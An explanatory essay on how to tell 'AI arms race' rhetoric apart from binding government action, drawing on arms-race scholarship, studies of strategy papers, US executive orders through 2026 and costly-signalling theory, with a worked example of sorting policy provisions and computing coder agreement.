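# Race Rhetoric and Government Action in AI: How to Tell Them Apart

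## What "AI arms race" means and who uses the phrase

"AI arms race" is a common name for the rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, over artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians, defence officials, company executives and journalists use it, and so do people who campaign against military AI. Since 2017 dozens of governments have also published AI strategy papers, which set out aims and planned steps but usually have no legal force of their own. These papers contain many passages about leading and sometimes about winning, which commentators often cite as proof that an arms race is under way.

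A race frame is language that presents AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. A government can use a race frame while doing very little, or do a great deal without ever mentioning a race, so the frame can't establish whether there is an arms race. It helps to start with what would establish that.

### What scholars mean by an arms race

The idea of an arms race became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals built warships to compete with each other. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA traces it through German rearmament in the 1930s to the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. When one side began to build, the others tried to match it. Anyone could work out who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles, although having more battleships didn't mean a navy could use them well.

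The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a stricter definition in 1979, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied it to AI. Wallace's conditions come to this:

- Two or more states raise their military spending at the same time and at an abnormal rate. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race the figure is above 10 percent, and it can reach 20 or 25.
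- The states have roughly comparable capabilities, and the foreign and defence policy of each depends heavily on the other's.
- The military rivalry itself causes the growth. If spending rises for domestic reasons that have nothing to do with the rival, it doesn't count.

Other scholars set a different threshold or none, though most look for a rapid build-up above normal levels. A state that modernises its forces at an ordinary pace is not in an arms race on Wallace's definition, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. The easiest condition to forget is that each side's build-up must be part of the reason for the other's, a pattern scholars call action and reaction.

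Much of what people call the AI race is commercial competition. OpenAI and Google, for example, would be competing even without China. Dozens of private companies build AI systems to sell them, and Lewis argues that revenue and market share are therefore the most reliable measures of who is doing well.

A contest for technological leadership is different from an arms race. Governments want their own economies to develop and adopt a technology early, because wealth and power tend to follow. Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race but readily granted that there might be a contest of this kind, and cited the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, national product per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew only 7 percent in Russia, which was slow to industrialise. That gap eventually had large military consequences, though steam engines and looms weren't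 arms. Scharre classes AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology that is used in weapons along with everything else.

### Two claims in one phrase

Someone who says the United States and China are in an AI arms race makes two claims. The first is that both governments are acting, by spending money, issuing rules, putting systems into military service or cutting off the other's supplies. The second is that each acts because of what the other does.

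Two governments that raise their AI budgets in the same year may be responding to the same breakthrough rather than to each other, so the increases alone don't show that they are racing. Officials can also worry constantly about a rival and still do nothing that an outsider could detect, or do something that hardly looks like racing.

American chip policy in September 2025 shows that race rhetoric can be a poor guide to government action. People who agreed that there was a race disagreed about restricting chip sales to China, the most obvious step a racing government might take. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported on a conference where Senator Ted Cruz wanted to put beating China ahead of regulating AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker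 AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export control but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Meanwhile the Trump administration, which had promised two months earlier to win the race, was advancing plans to let AMD and its competitor Nvidia sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

### The phrase from 2015 to 2026

Early prominent users of the phrase wanted to prevent a race. In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, warning that a global arms race would be nearly inevitable if one major military power pushed ahead with them.

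Governments gave the phrase its present meaning in 2017. China's State Council published a plan that July to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Putin's remark as typical of growing arms race rhetoric. American defence officials were more careful at first. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said while asking for more money that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States had not yet joined it. By 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer, was warning about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

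By late 2019, the phrase had reached electoral politics. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, said in a televised debate that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China, and pointed to Chinese data and research spending. Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better, and much the same debate has continued since.

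On July 23, 2025, the American government used the race frame in the title of its main policy document, the AI Action Plan. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that the plan's express goal was "winning". President Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, sounded quite different at an AI summit. Whelan's *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development* reports his announcement that China would organise an international body to develop AI jointly, so that it would not become a game for a few countries and companies. Li's words are no better evidence of what China does than Trump's are of what America does, but they do show that only one of the two governments was using a race frame to address the world that summer.

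The reasons American officials give are fairly consistent. At a congressional hearing described in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Representative John Moolenaar argued that AI is already changing how armies fight, governments run and companies operate, so the country must not let Beijing dominate it. A version of the argument that rests on more assumptions took hold in the Biden administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across the whole range of mental work, was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a permanent advantage. Together, these premises make even a short lead worth almost any sacrifice, but a race looks much less urgent without one of them, such as the permanence of the advantage.

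By October 2026 the argument had shifted to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States both have a vital interest in preventing a race to build it. The paper compares such a race to the nuclear arms race and concludes that the secrecy and technology controls of that period have not yet appeared.

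### Does the spending look like an arms race?

Scharre applied Wallace's test in 2021 and found that the United States and China were arguably comparable and interdependent rivals, as the test requires, but that military AI did not meet its spending condition. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre argued that counting private investment would raise the AI figure but weaken the case for calling it an arms race, because most private money doesn't go into weapons.

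One weakness in this comparison is that Wallace's threshold is for how fast spending grows, while 0.7 percent is a share. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 31 percent a year, three times Wallace's 10 percent.

It would be a mistake to declare an arms race on that basis, though. Wallace was writing about growth in military outlays as a whole, where 10 percent is an enormous amount of money, and a small budget line can triple without anyone outside the ministry noticing. A request is also not the same as money spent. And an arms race takes two, so the American series needs a Chinese one beside it, which neither Scharre's spending argument nor Transformer's article supplies. (The American numbers don't sit well together either: $5 billion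 in one year by one count, $0.8 billion requested for the next by another. What counts as "AI" evidently matters more than any trend.)

Scharre's 2021 figures are out of date, but the conclusion hasn't changed. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre estimated that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military's organisational culture can absorb the technology.

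Scharre was still worried about military AI. Scharre's article uses the term "security dilemma" instead, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as a situation where many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one military automates its decisions to gain speed, its rival may feel obliged to automate too, even if the machines decide badly, and both may end up with wars they can't control. They may also rush systems into service with too little testing. These dangers come from states reacting to each other and don't depend on how fast spending grows. So Scharre rejected the claim of an abnormal build-up but kept much of the claim that states are reacting to each other.

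Some scholars do speak of arms races. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, point out that AI is entering command systems and military doctrines. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a paper written in cooperation with the Austrian defence ministry, argues that the United States and China really are in a contest that the first to arrive will win. Every other state, in Späth's account, is in a different position because it can get good enough AI without building the most advanced models itself. Späth can draw on several years of wars in which armies used AI to find and strike targets, which Scharre couldn't. Those wars, in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, are strong evidence that governments are acting, but they provide little evidence about whether Washington and Beijing are arming because of each other.

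### What the strategy papers contain

Another way to approach the question is to read what governments write. Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter did this for *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), using 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. From work in innovation economics, critical geopolitics and international relations they derived four features on which an arms race and an innovation race should differ, and examined the papers for each. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), summarise the results:

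- **Payoffs.** In an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss. The papers waver. Their authors treat talent, patents and research results as assets in a struggle for relative advantage, and also praise international standards from which everyone benefits. The American papers lean towards the struggle and the European ones, with exceptions, towards shared gains.
- **Actors.** An arms race has states that behave as single units. Here governments present themselves as steering networks. In China these join ministries, provinces and leading companies; the American papers celebrate a free-market "ecosystem".
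- **Motives.** Security appears everywhere, tangled up with economic growth and national status.
- **The technology.** For an arms race AI would have to be a weapon. It occasionally is, as in a Chinese document that mentions "killer bees". Far more often it is a key technology for the whole economy, and the governments leave its exact meaning open.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that "arms race" distorts the picture and propose "geopolitical innovation race", a contest for technological supremacy in which the competitors also cooperate. The term describes the 34 strategy papers convincingly, but a government can write about shared standards while its army buys drones, and the papers won't show those purchases. The sample is also getting old. The government documents that the German summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the American controls on chip exports to China of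 October 2022, and long before the plan of July 2025. Schmid and colleagues note that the American state and its AI industry have drawn closer since 2025. "Innovation race" also keeps the word "race", which is slightly awkward for people who also argue that the metaphor hardens the rivalry it describes.

A related study, which Lambach also worked on, reached somewhat different results. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) reconstructed the stories that the same three powers tell about AI in government documents. Its results reinforce the expectation of an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU more of a bystander that hopes to write the rules. They also suggest that the pursuit of status may be one of the causes of the race.

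An earlier paper, *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023), describes the method. The researchers coded each document for its setting (whether the world appears hostile or cooperative), its characters (what motives the other powers have) and its plot (what the government wants and how it means to achieve it). Explicit references to the other powers were "few and far between", so the researchers also coded general phrases such as "competitors" and worked out from the context who was meant. That is reasonable, but it means that part of the rivalry in the results depends on the coders' judgement about unnamed rivals. A document that names the rival and the rival's act would be much better evidence that governments react to each other.

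### Companies and the race frame

Several critics are most interested in who benefits from talk of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) supports this conclusion by arguing that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

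Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors then traced how the technology industry used the race frame, and one of them, a journalist, told the story in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The account begins with the American reaction to China's 2017 plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors argued similarly for military spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to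 spend five times as much on AI. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

When the government then asked for comments on its coming Action Plan, companies used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and milder warnings from Anthropic and Google. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer what the incentive is: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

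This is good evidence that companies promoted the frame and had something to gain from it. It doesn't show that the frame is false, since people with contracts to win can be right about China. Nor does it show that lobbying moved the government. The frame also had users with no product to sell, including the researchers of 2015, so the claim by the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* that industry-motivated actors have been its main users since the mid-2010s needs some qualification. And there is testimony that officials meant it. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China, and that the staff were blunter about this in private than in public. A frame that existed only for show would more likely have faded once the microphones were off. (Transformer, for its part, discloses that its main funder also paid for think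 tanks that, by its own account, shaped that administration's views.)

If the critics are right that American spending rose because companies at home pushed for it, the increase falls outside Wallace's definition of an arms race, which excludes domestically driven growth of any size. The war historian Lawrence Freedman argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that states can lock themselves into competitions as much through domestic pressure as through real geopolitical need. In practice the two causes mix, because lobbyists need a believable rival to point to.

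Critics worry that false talk of a race could start a real one. In a 2018 conference paper on the rhetoric and risks of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race story is dangerous, as well as the race itself. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) builds on their point, arguing that people who expect a rival team to overrun them take fewer precautions and talk to each other less, whether or not the rival is racing. The October 2026 paper on superintelligence applies this to China, which may not be racing now but may feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely accepted. One could check this forecast by looking for Chinese measures that follow American ones and cite them.

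### Leadership language in other countries

Most governments with an AI strategy are outside the United States and China. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for national AI strategies across 205 states and found 95 countries with one. They coded 74 strategies they could obtain in English, recording whether each goal, approach and principle was present.

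| Element of the strategy | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Build national capacity | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | 59 |
| Protect human rights | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Four in five strategies aim for leadership in AI, and one in five has a national security goal. The leadership aim is too common to be a useful sign of an arms race, and its meaning varies a lot. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for instance, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub, which means competing with other African economies for investment and talent. Faveri and Bhasin coded leadership aims and did not count the word "race", so 59 is best read as an upper limit on how many strategies with a leadership goal could use the race frame, and the true number is probably much lower.

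The figure for national security, by contrast, may be too low. Faveri and Bhasin included only AI documents that cover a whole country, which excluded papers for a single sector, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department. They note that security aims may appear in separate national security strategies. The table could therefore include a country's peaceable national AI strategy but omit its ambitious military one.

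## Sorting the sentences of a strategy paper by whom they bind

A strategy paper usually mixes several kinds of sentence. Within a page or two, a government may declare that it is in a race, hope to lead the world, suggest that an agency review some regulations, and repeat an instruction that officials already have to follow. People who cite the paper as proof of an arms race tend to quote the declaration. A reader has to examine each sentence separately to find out whether the paper obliges anyone to do anything.

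A provision, the unit to sort, is a single statement of what is, should be or must be done. It can be shorter than a sentence. For example, the invented sentence "To win the race, agencies should share their data" contains a claim about a race and a proposal about data. It's best to separate them, because otherwise the claim makes the proposal look weightier than it is.

### Six questions for each provision

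1. Who must act? A named office can miss a deadline, while "America" and "we" can't.
2. How strong is the verb? American drafters use "shall" for a duty. "Should" marks advice, "will aim to" marks an intention, and "is" only describes.
3. By when? Without a date, an agency can always claim that it is still working on the task.
4. Under what authority? The author needs some power over whoever has to act, such as a statute or a president's control of the executive branch.
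5. With what money? Look for an appropriation, which is a legislature's legal permission to spend a stated sum, or at least for the name of an existing budget.
6. Who checks? It could be a court, a legislature, an outside auditor, or only the office that wrote the plan.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did part of this work for the American AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its tracker (CSET, 2025) lists the plan's key provisions with the office responsible for each, the organisations that should support it, and the type of action it should take. This covers the actor and some of the verb, but readers have to find the authority, money and oversight themselves, usually in other documents.

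### Four classes

The answers sort provisions into four classes:

- A race frame is talk of a contest between states, and nobody has to do anything about it.
- An aim is a result that the author wants, or a step that the author intends to take, with no duty on anyone to bring it about.
- A recommendation is a specific step that the author proposes to someone identifiable, who is free to ignore it.
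- An order or rule obliges someone identifiable to act, or to refrain from acting, under an authority that the author really has.

A provision that seems to fit two classes belongs in the last class on this list whose definition it meets. Plain statements of fact that don't involve a contest fit none of the classes, and leaving them out of the count does no harm.

The actor, verb and authority determine a provision's class. Its deadline, funding and compliance checks affect how much to expect from it, but not its class. An order with no deadline or budget is therefore still an order, though it may be unwise to rely on it.

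### Six real provisions

The Action Plan's introduction contains the sentence "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". No official could obey or disobey that sentence, so it is a race frame.

Nearly the same words appear in a document with legal force. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The text in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) begins with a statement of purpose that describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance". This race frame is part of a preamble and instructs no one, even though the president signed it, so anyone who labelled whole documents rather than provisions would misclassify it.

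The same order does contain duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the Department of Energy had 120 days, until late March 2026, to catalogue datasets suitable for AI research. This requirement is an order because it gives a named department a task and a deadline, and the president has authority over that department.

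Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025 is harder to sort because it combines a legal-sounding phrase with the language of a contest. The extract in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* begins by making it "the policy of the United States" to sustain and enhance the country's global AI dominance. This provision describes a result the president wants and gives nobody a step to take, so by the rule of starting from the bottom it is an aim. The next sentence is plainly an order, because it gives a list of named officials 180 days to produce an action plan. The Action Plan exists because of that order. The White House published the plan one day after the 180 days ran out, although the officials only had to submit it to the president by then and may well have done so.

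The Action Plan's call to remove rules that hinder AI is an example of a recommendation. The plan lists it under "Recommended Policy Actions" and gives the lead to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarises it as "examining and removing onerous regulations". The House Science Committee's background paper for a hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), also refers to the plan's "policy recommendations" and treats them as material for possible legislation.

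But some recommendations are backed by an executive order. This recommendation cites a deregulation order that Trump signed in January 2025, which agencies had to follow whether or not the plan mentioned it. The plan also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, and Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day. It helps to check for such an order before dismissing a recommendation as advice.

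The sixth provision comes from the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government in January 2025. The plan recommends expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, at least twentyfold by 2030. This recommendation is more precise than much of the American plan because it gives a quantity and a date, but Clifford was an adviser and couldn't oblige ministers to follow it. The government accepted it the same day, which made the expansion a government aim, though the computers still needed a budget.

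| Provision | Who must act | Verb | By when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan: the country is in a race | Nobody | "is" | No date | Race frame |
| Genesis Mission order: America is in a race | Nobody | "is" | No date | Race frame |
| Order 14179: sustain and enhance dominance | Nobody in particular | "is the policy" | No date | Aim |
| Action Plan: remove onerous regulations | Budget office, with all agencies | Recommended | No date | Recommendation |
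| British plan: twenty times the computing | The government | Recommended | 2030 | Recommendation |
| Genesis Mission order: catalogue datasets | Department of Energy | Must | 120 days | Order |

### Checking that two people sort alike

Someone who already has a view about the AI race may see orders everywhere, or nowhere. The usual safeguard is for two people to sort the same provisions without conferring and then compare results. The share on which they agree is a flattering measure, because two people sorting at random would also agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction that researchers now call Cohen's kappa:

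κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of provisions on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each class. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two coders, Ana and Ben, sort 50 provisions. (The numbers are made up.) The rows show Ana's choices and the columns Ben's:

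| | Race frame | Aim | Recommendation | Order | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race frame | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Aim | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Recommendation | 0 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Order | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben's total | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 50 |

They agree on the 8 + 9 + 14 + 3 = 34 provisions on the diagonal, out of 50, so pₒ = 0.68. Each of them called 10 of the 50 provisions race frames. If they had done so at random, both would have picked that class for the same provision 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time. The same calculation gives 0.09 for aims, 0.16 for recommendations and 0.01 for orders, so chance agreement is the sum, pₑ = 0.30. Then κ = (0.68 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.54.

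By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". It would be unwise to publish a count of orders and race frames with that level of agreement. Eight of the 16 disagreements in the table are between aims and recommendations. Ana and Ben might settle these by agreeing that a provision naming both an agency and a step is a recommendation, even without the word "should". If both then classed all eight as recommendations, kappa would rise to 0.76. They would need to test the rule on new provisions, since they would have designed it to fit the old ones.

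Calculating kappa for orders alone is also useful, because orders are what a reader most wants to find. Ana and Ben agreed on whether a provision was an order in 46 of 50 cases, or 92 percent. But orders are so rare that chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.56. They agreed on three of the seven provisions that at least one of them called an order.

### What kind of document is it?

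Two provisions with the same "shall" can differ enormously in force if one is in a statute and the other in a memo. American instruments rank roughly like this, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Instrument | Whom it obliges | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone it covers, including companies and the government | A new act of Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto |
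| Regulation | Anyone a statute allows the agency to regulate | A new rule, usually after public comment, which opponents can challenge in court |
| Executive order | Federal agencies; outsiders only where a statute gives the president power over them | The president's signature, on any day |
| Presidential memorandum | Much the same as an executive order | The president's signature, often with less publicity |
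| Departmental memorandum | The department's own staff | A decision by the head of the department |
| Strategy | Nobody by itself | A new strategy, or neglect |
| Speech | Nobody | Another speech |

The American controls on chip exports are regulations, for example, while the War Department's AI memorandum is a departmental one. (China's plans don't fit this ladder, since their force depends on how the party and the state use them.)

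Executive orders cause the most confusion because they look so much like laws. Ballotpedia explains that they have numbers, appear in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and cite the authority the president is using. But an executive order can't change a statute, and it binds people outside the government only if a statute allows it. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". Trump wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state's law, so he used the December 2025 order to direct the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

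A June 2026 order on AI and security shows the other limit. In it, Trump gave federal agencies firm tasks but could only ask companies for help. According to SOFX, a defence news site, he asked developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to voluntarily give the government access to advanced systems up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order's entry in the policy database AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, marks the whole document as enacted, which is correct but could mislead readers into thinking that companies had to hand over their models.

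A provision can also be fully binding and matter little. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* gives the full text. The order names federal agencies as the actors, uses the verb "shall", and clearly falls within the president's authority over agencies' letters and websites, but it is almost no help in studying arms races.

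The order still illustrates the ladder well. Trump had to define "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the definition of "artificial intelligence" in a statute, because only Congress can change the statute. The order also doesn't apply to statutory documents, and it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose new wording for a law. Two clauses at the end, both standard in executive orders, cover money and checking. Agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it can't supply money that Congress hasn't granted. The order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, which leaves the checking largely to the president's own staff.

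The European Union makes a similar distinction under different names. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, is law in every member state as soon as it takes effect, without national parliaments having to pass anything. The term can mislead American readers, because an EU regulation ranks with a statute rather than with an agency's rule. A communication is a paper in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out its views and plans. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is a communication and binds no one, although the Commission may later propose laws to carry out parts of it.

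### Executive Order 14110: binding for fifteen months

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, would have scored well on the six questions. It assigned dozens of tasks to named agencies, with deadlines. Unlike Trump's voluntary scheme of 2026, it also bound private companies. Those training the most powerful models had to report their safety tests to the government, a requirement Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry.

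Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office and just under fifteen months after it was issued. He later described it as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". A president can revoke a memorandum just as easily. Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence* reports that Trump has also rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI by issuing a new one.

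Some of Biden's AI policy outlasted the revocation of his order. His budget office's memorandum on how agencies should use AI stayed in place until Trump's budget office replaced it in April 2025. The duty to report safety tests had less protection. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made companies report regularly, but it hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. If it had, the new administration would have needed to repeal the rule, as well as revoke the order, to end the duty.

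The statute has so far outlasted both presidents' orders. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act on January 1, 2021, as part of a defence bill, over Trump's veto, which concerned other parts of the bill. Counsel Stack, a legal website, still lists the act's definitions as current law, including the definition of "artificial intelligence" that Trump needed for his 2026 renaming order. Order 14110 now appears as an editorial note beneath the act, for example in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code.

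When an order turns up in a search, the next step is to check whether it is still in force. A revoked order is good evidence that a government acted at the time, but readers can infer little from it about what the next government is doing.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post. Readers might expect a new agency or even a military unit from the name, so the announcement is a good test of the procedure.

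The post gives the Force an aim. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force would coordinate the work of federal agencies so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. The renaming order of September 29 doesn't mention it.

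The Force adopted a charter, the second document, at its first official meeting on October 15. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day clock, which will run out on February 12, 2027. The Force therefore rests on a social media post and a charter that it adopted itself. News coverage of the launch mentions no statute or executive order behind either. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. On the ladder of instruments, the Force belongs somewhere near the departmental memorandum.

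That is enough to give officials work to do, because a president can direct subordinates with little formality. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, one under each vice chair, and a study of AI risks. The Force must give Trump a report by the end of the 120 days. These tasks have named officials and a deadline, so they can count as modest orders.

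The position is different for companies. The Force's leaders warned AI developers that late notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The wording is firm, but Clayton told CNBC in an interview about the first meeting that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and both could enforce the law before the Force existed. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The charter reportedly proposes to examine whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacks, which is at most a step towards a rule.

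Coverage of the announcement, the charter and the first meeting gives no budget. The Force may be using its members' staff and funds, which would be normal for a task force drawn from several agencies.

The Force has nevertheless obtained some dated promises. At the White House in late September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord that Trump calls "morally binding". On December 3 members of the Force met six of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to discuss carrying it out. According to the White House statement in Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to check how safe their models are, but they only "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. Under the four classes both promises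 are aims, because nobody has a duty to keep them. The promise to hire an auditor is much easier to check, and breaking it will be harder to excuse.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in the same weeks, and its legal footing is clearer because federal prosecutors work for the department and are plainly under its authority. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a departmental memorandum of October 13 that gives the group six functions, including organising the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI. The instruction to prosecutors is mildly worded, however. They "should, from time to time" notify the group about AI cases if it asks. The Force's warning to companies was fiercely worded but had no new power behind it.

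None of this makes the Force a sham, since its report could lead to binding rules and officials this senior can get companies to act without any. But it is a poor example of American mobilisation for an AI race, because most of its known work concerns cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, and little of it is aimed at a rival. Race talk may still matter here in a way the four classes don't capture. NDTV reports that Trump has rejected pleas for more regulation, insisting that it would hinder the United States in its AI competition with China. If that is the true reason, the race frame has helped to prevent rules, and a count of orders leaves out rules that a government decided not to make.

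### Can words commit a government anyway?

Governments sometimes keep unenforceable promises, and rivals sometimes believe them. A reader who judges statements by their legal force might therefore dismiss some important ones.

Political scientists have thought about this mostly in connection with threats and war. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. A rival has little reason to believe such a statement, because a government that was bluffing would say the same thing. "We will win the AI race" can be cheap talk, since a president might say it whether they meant to double the military's AI budget or do nothing.

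A costly signal is more informative, since a bluffer would be less willing to pay for it. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways in which a signal can be costly. A government can sink costs, by spending something now that it can't get back. Or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Mobilising troops is the usual example of sinking costs. A leader who makes a public pledge is tying hands, provided that voters or allies would punish a retreat. (Scholars call that punishment an audience cost.)

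Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ in two respects at once. The government pays a sunk cost at the outset and pays it whatever happens next, while tied hands cost it something later and only if it breaks its word. Separating the two respects gives four kinds of signal:

| | Paid whatever the government does next | Depends on whether it keeps its word |
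|---|---|---|
| Paid at the outset | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Installment costs are fixed costs that fall due in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The money spent on building the base is sunk, but Quek estimates that maintaining it would cost about $260 million a year if it held 20 warheads. Reducible costs are those the government pays in advance and can recover by doing what it promised. The cost of a military data centre would be at least partly reducible if the centre were useful only if the army went ahead with its AI programme.

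Quek also points out that when a government announces that it will build a base, it hasn't yet sunk any construction costs, and won't until it builds. It is promising future installments, which it may fail to pay, so it may need something else, such as tied hands, to make the promise believable. The same applies to many AI announcements, such as when a government announces a large computing programme but hasn't yet signed a contract.

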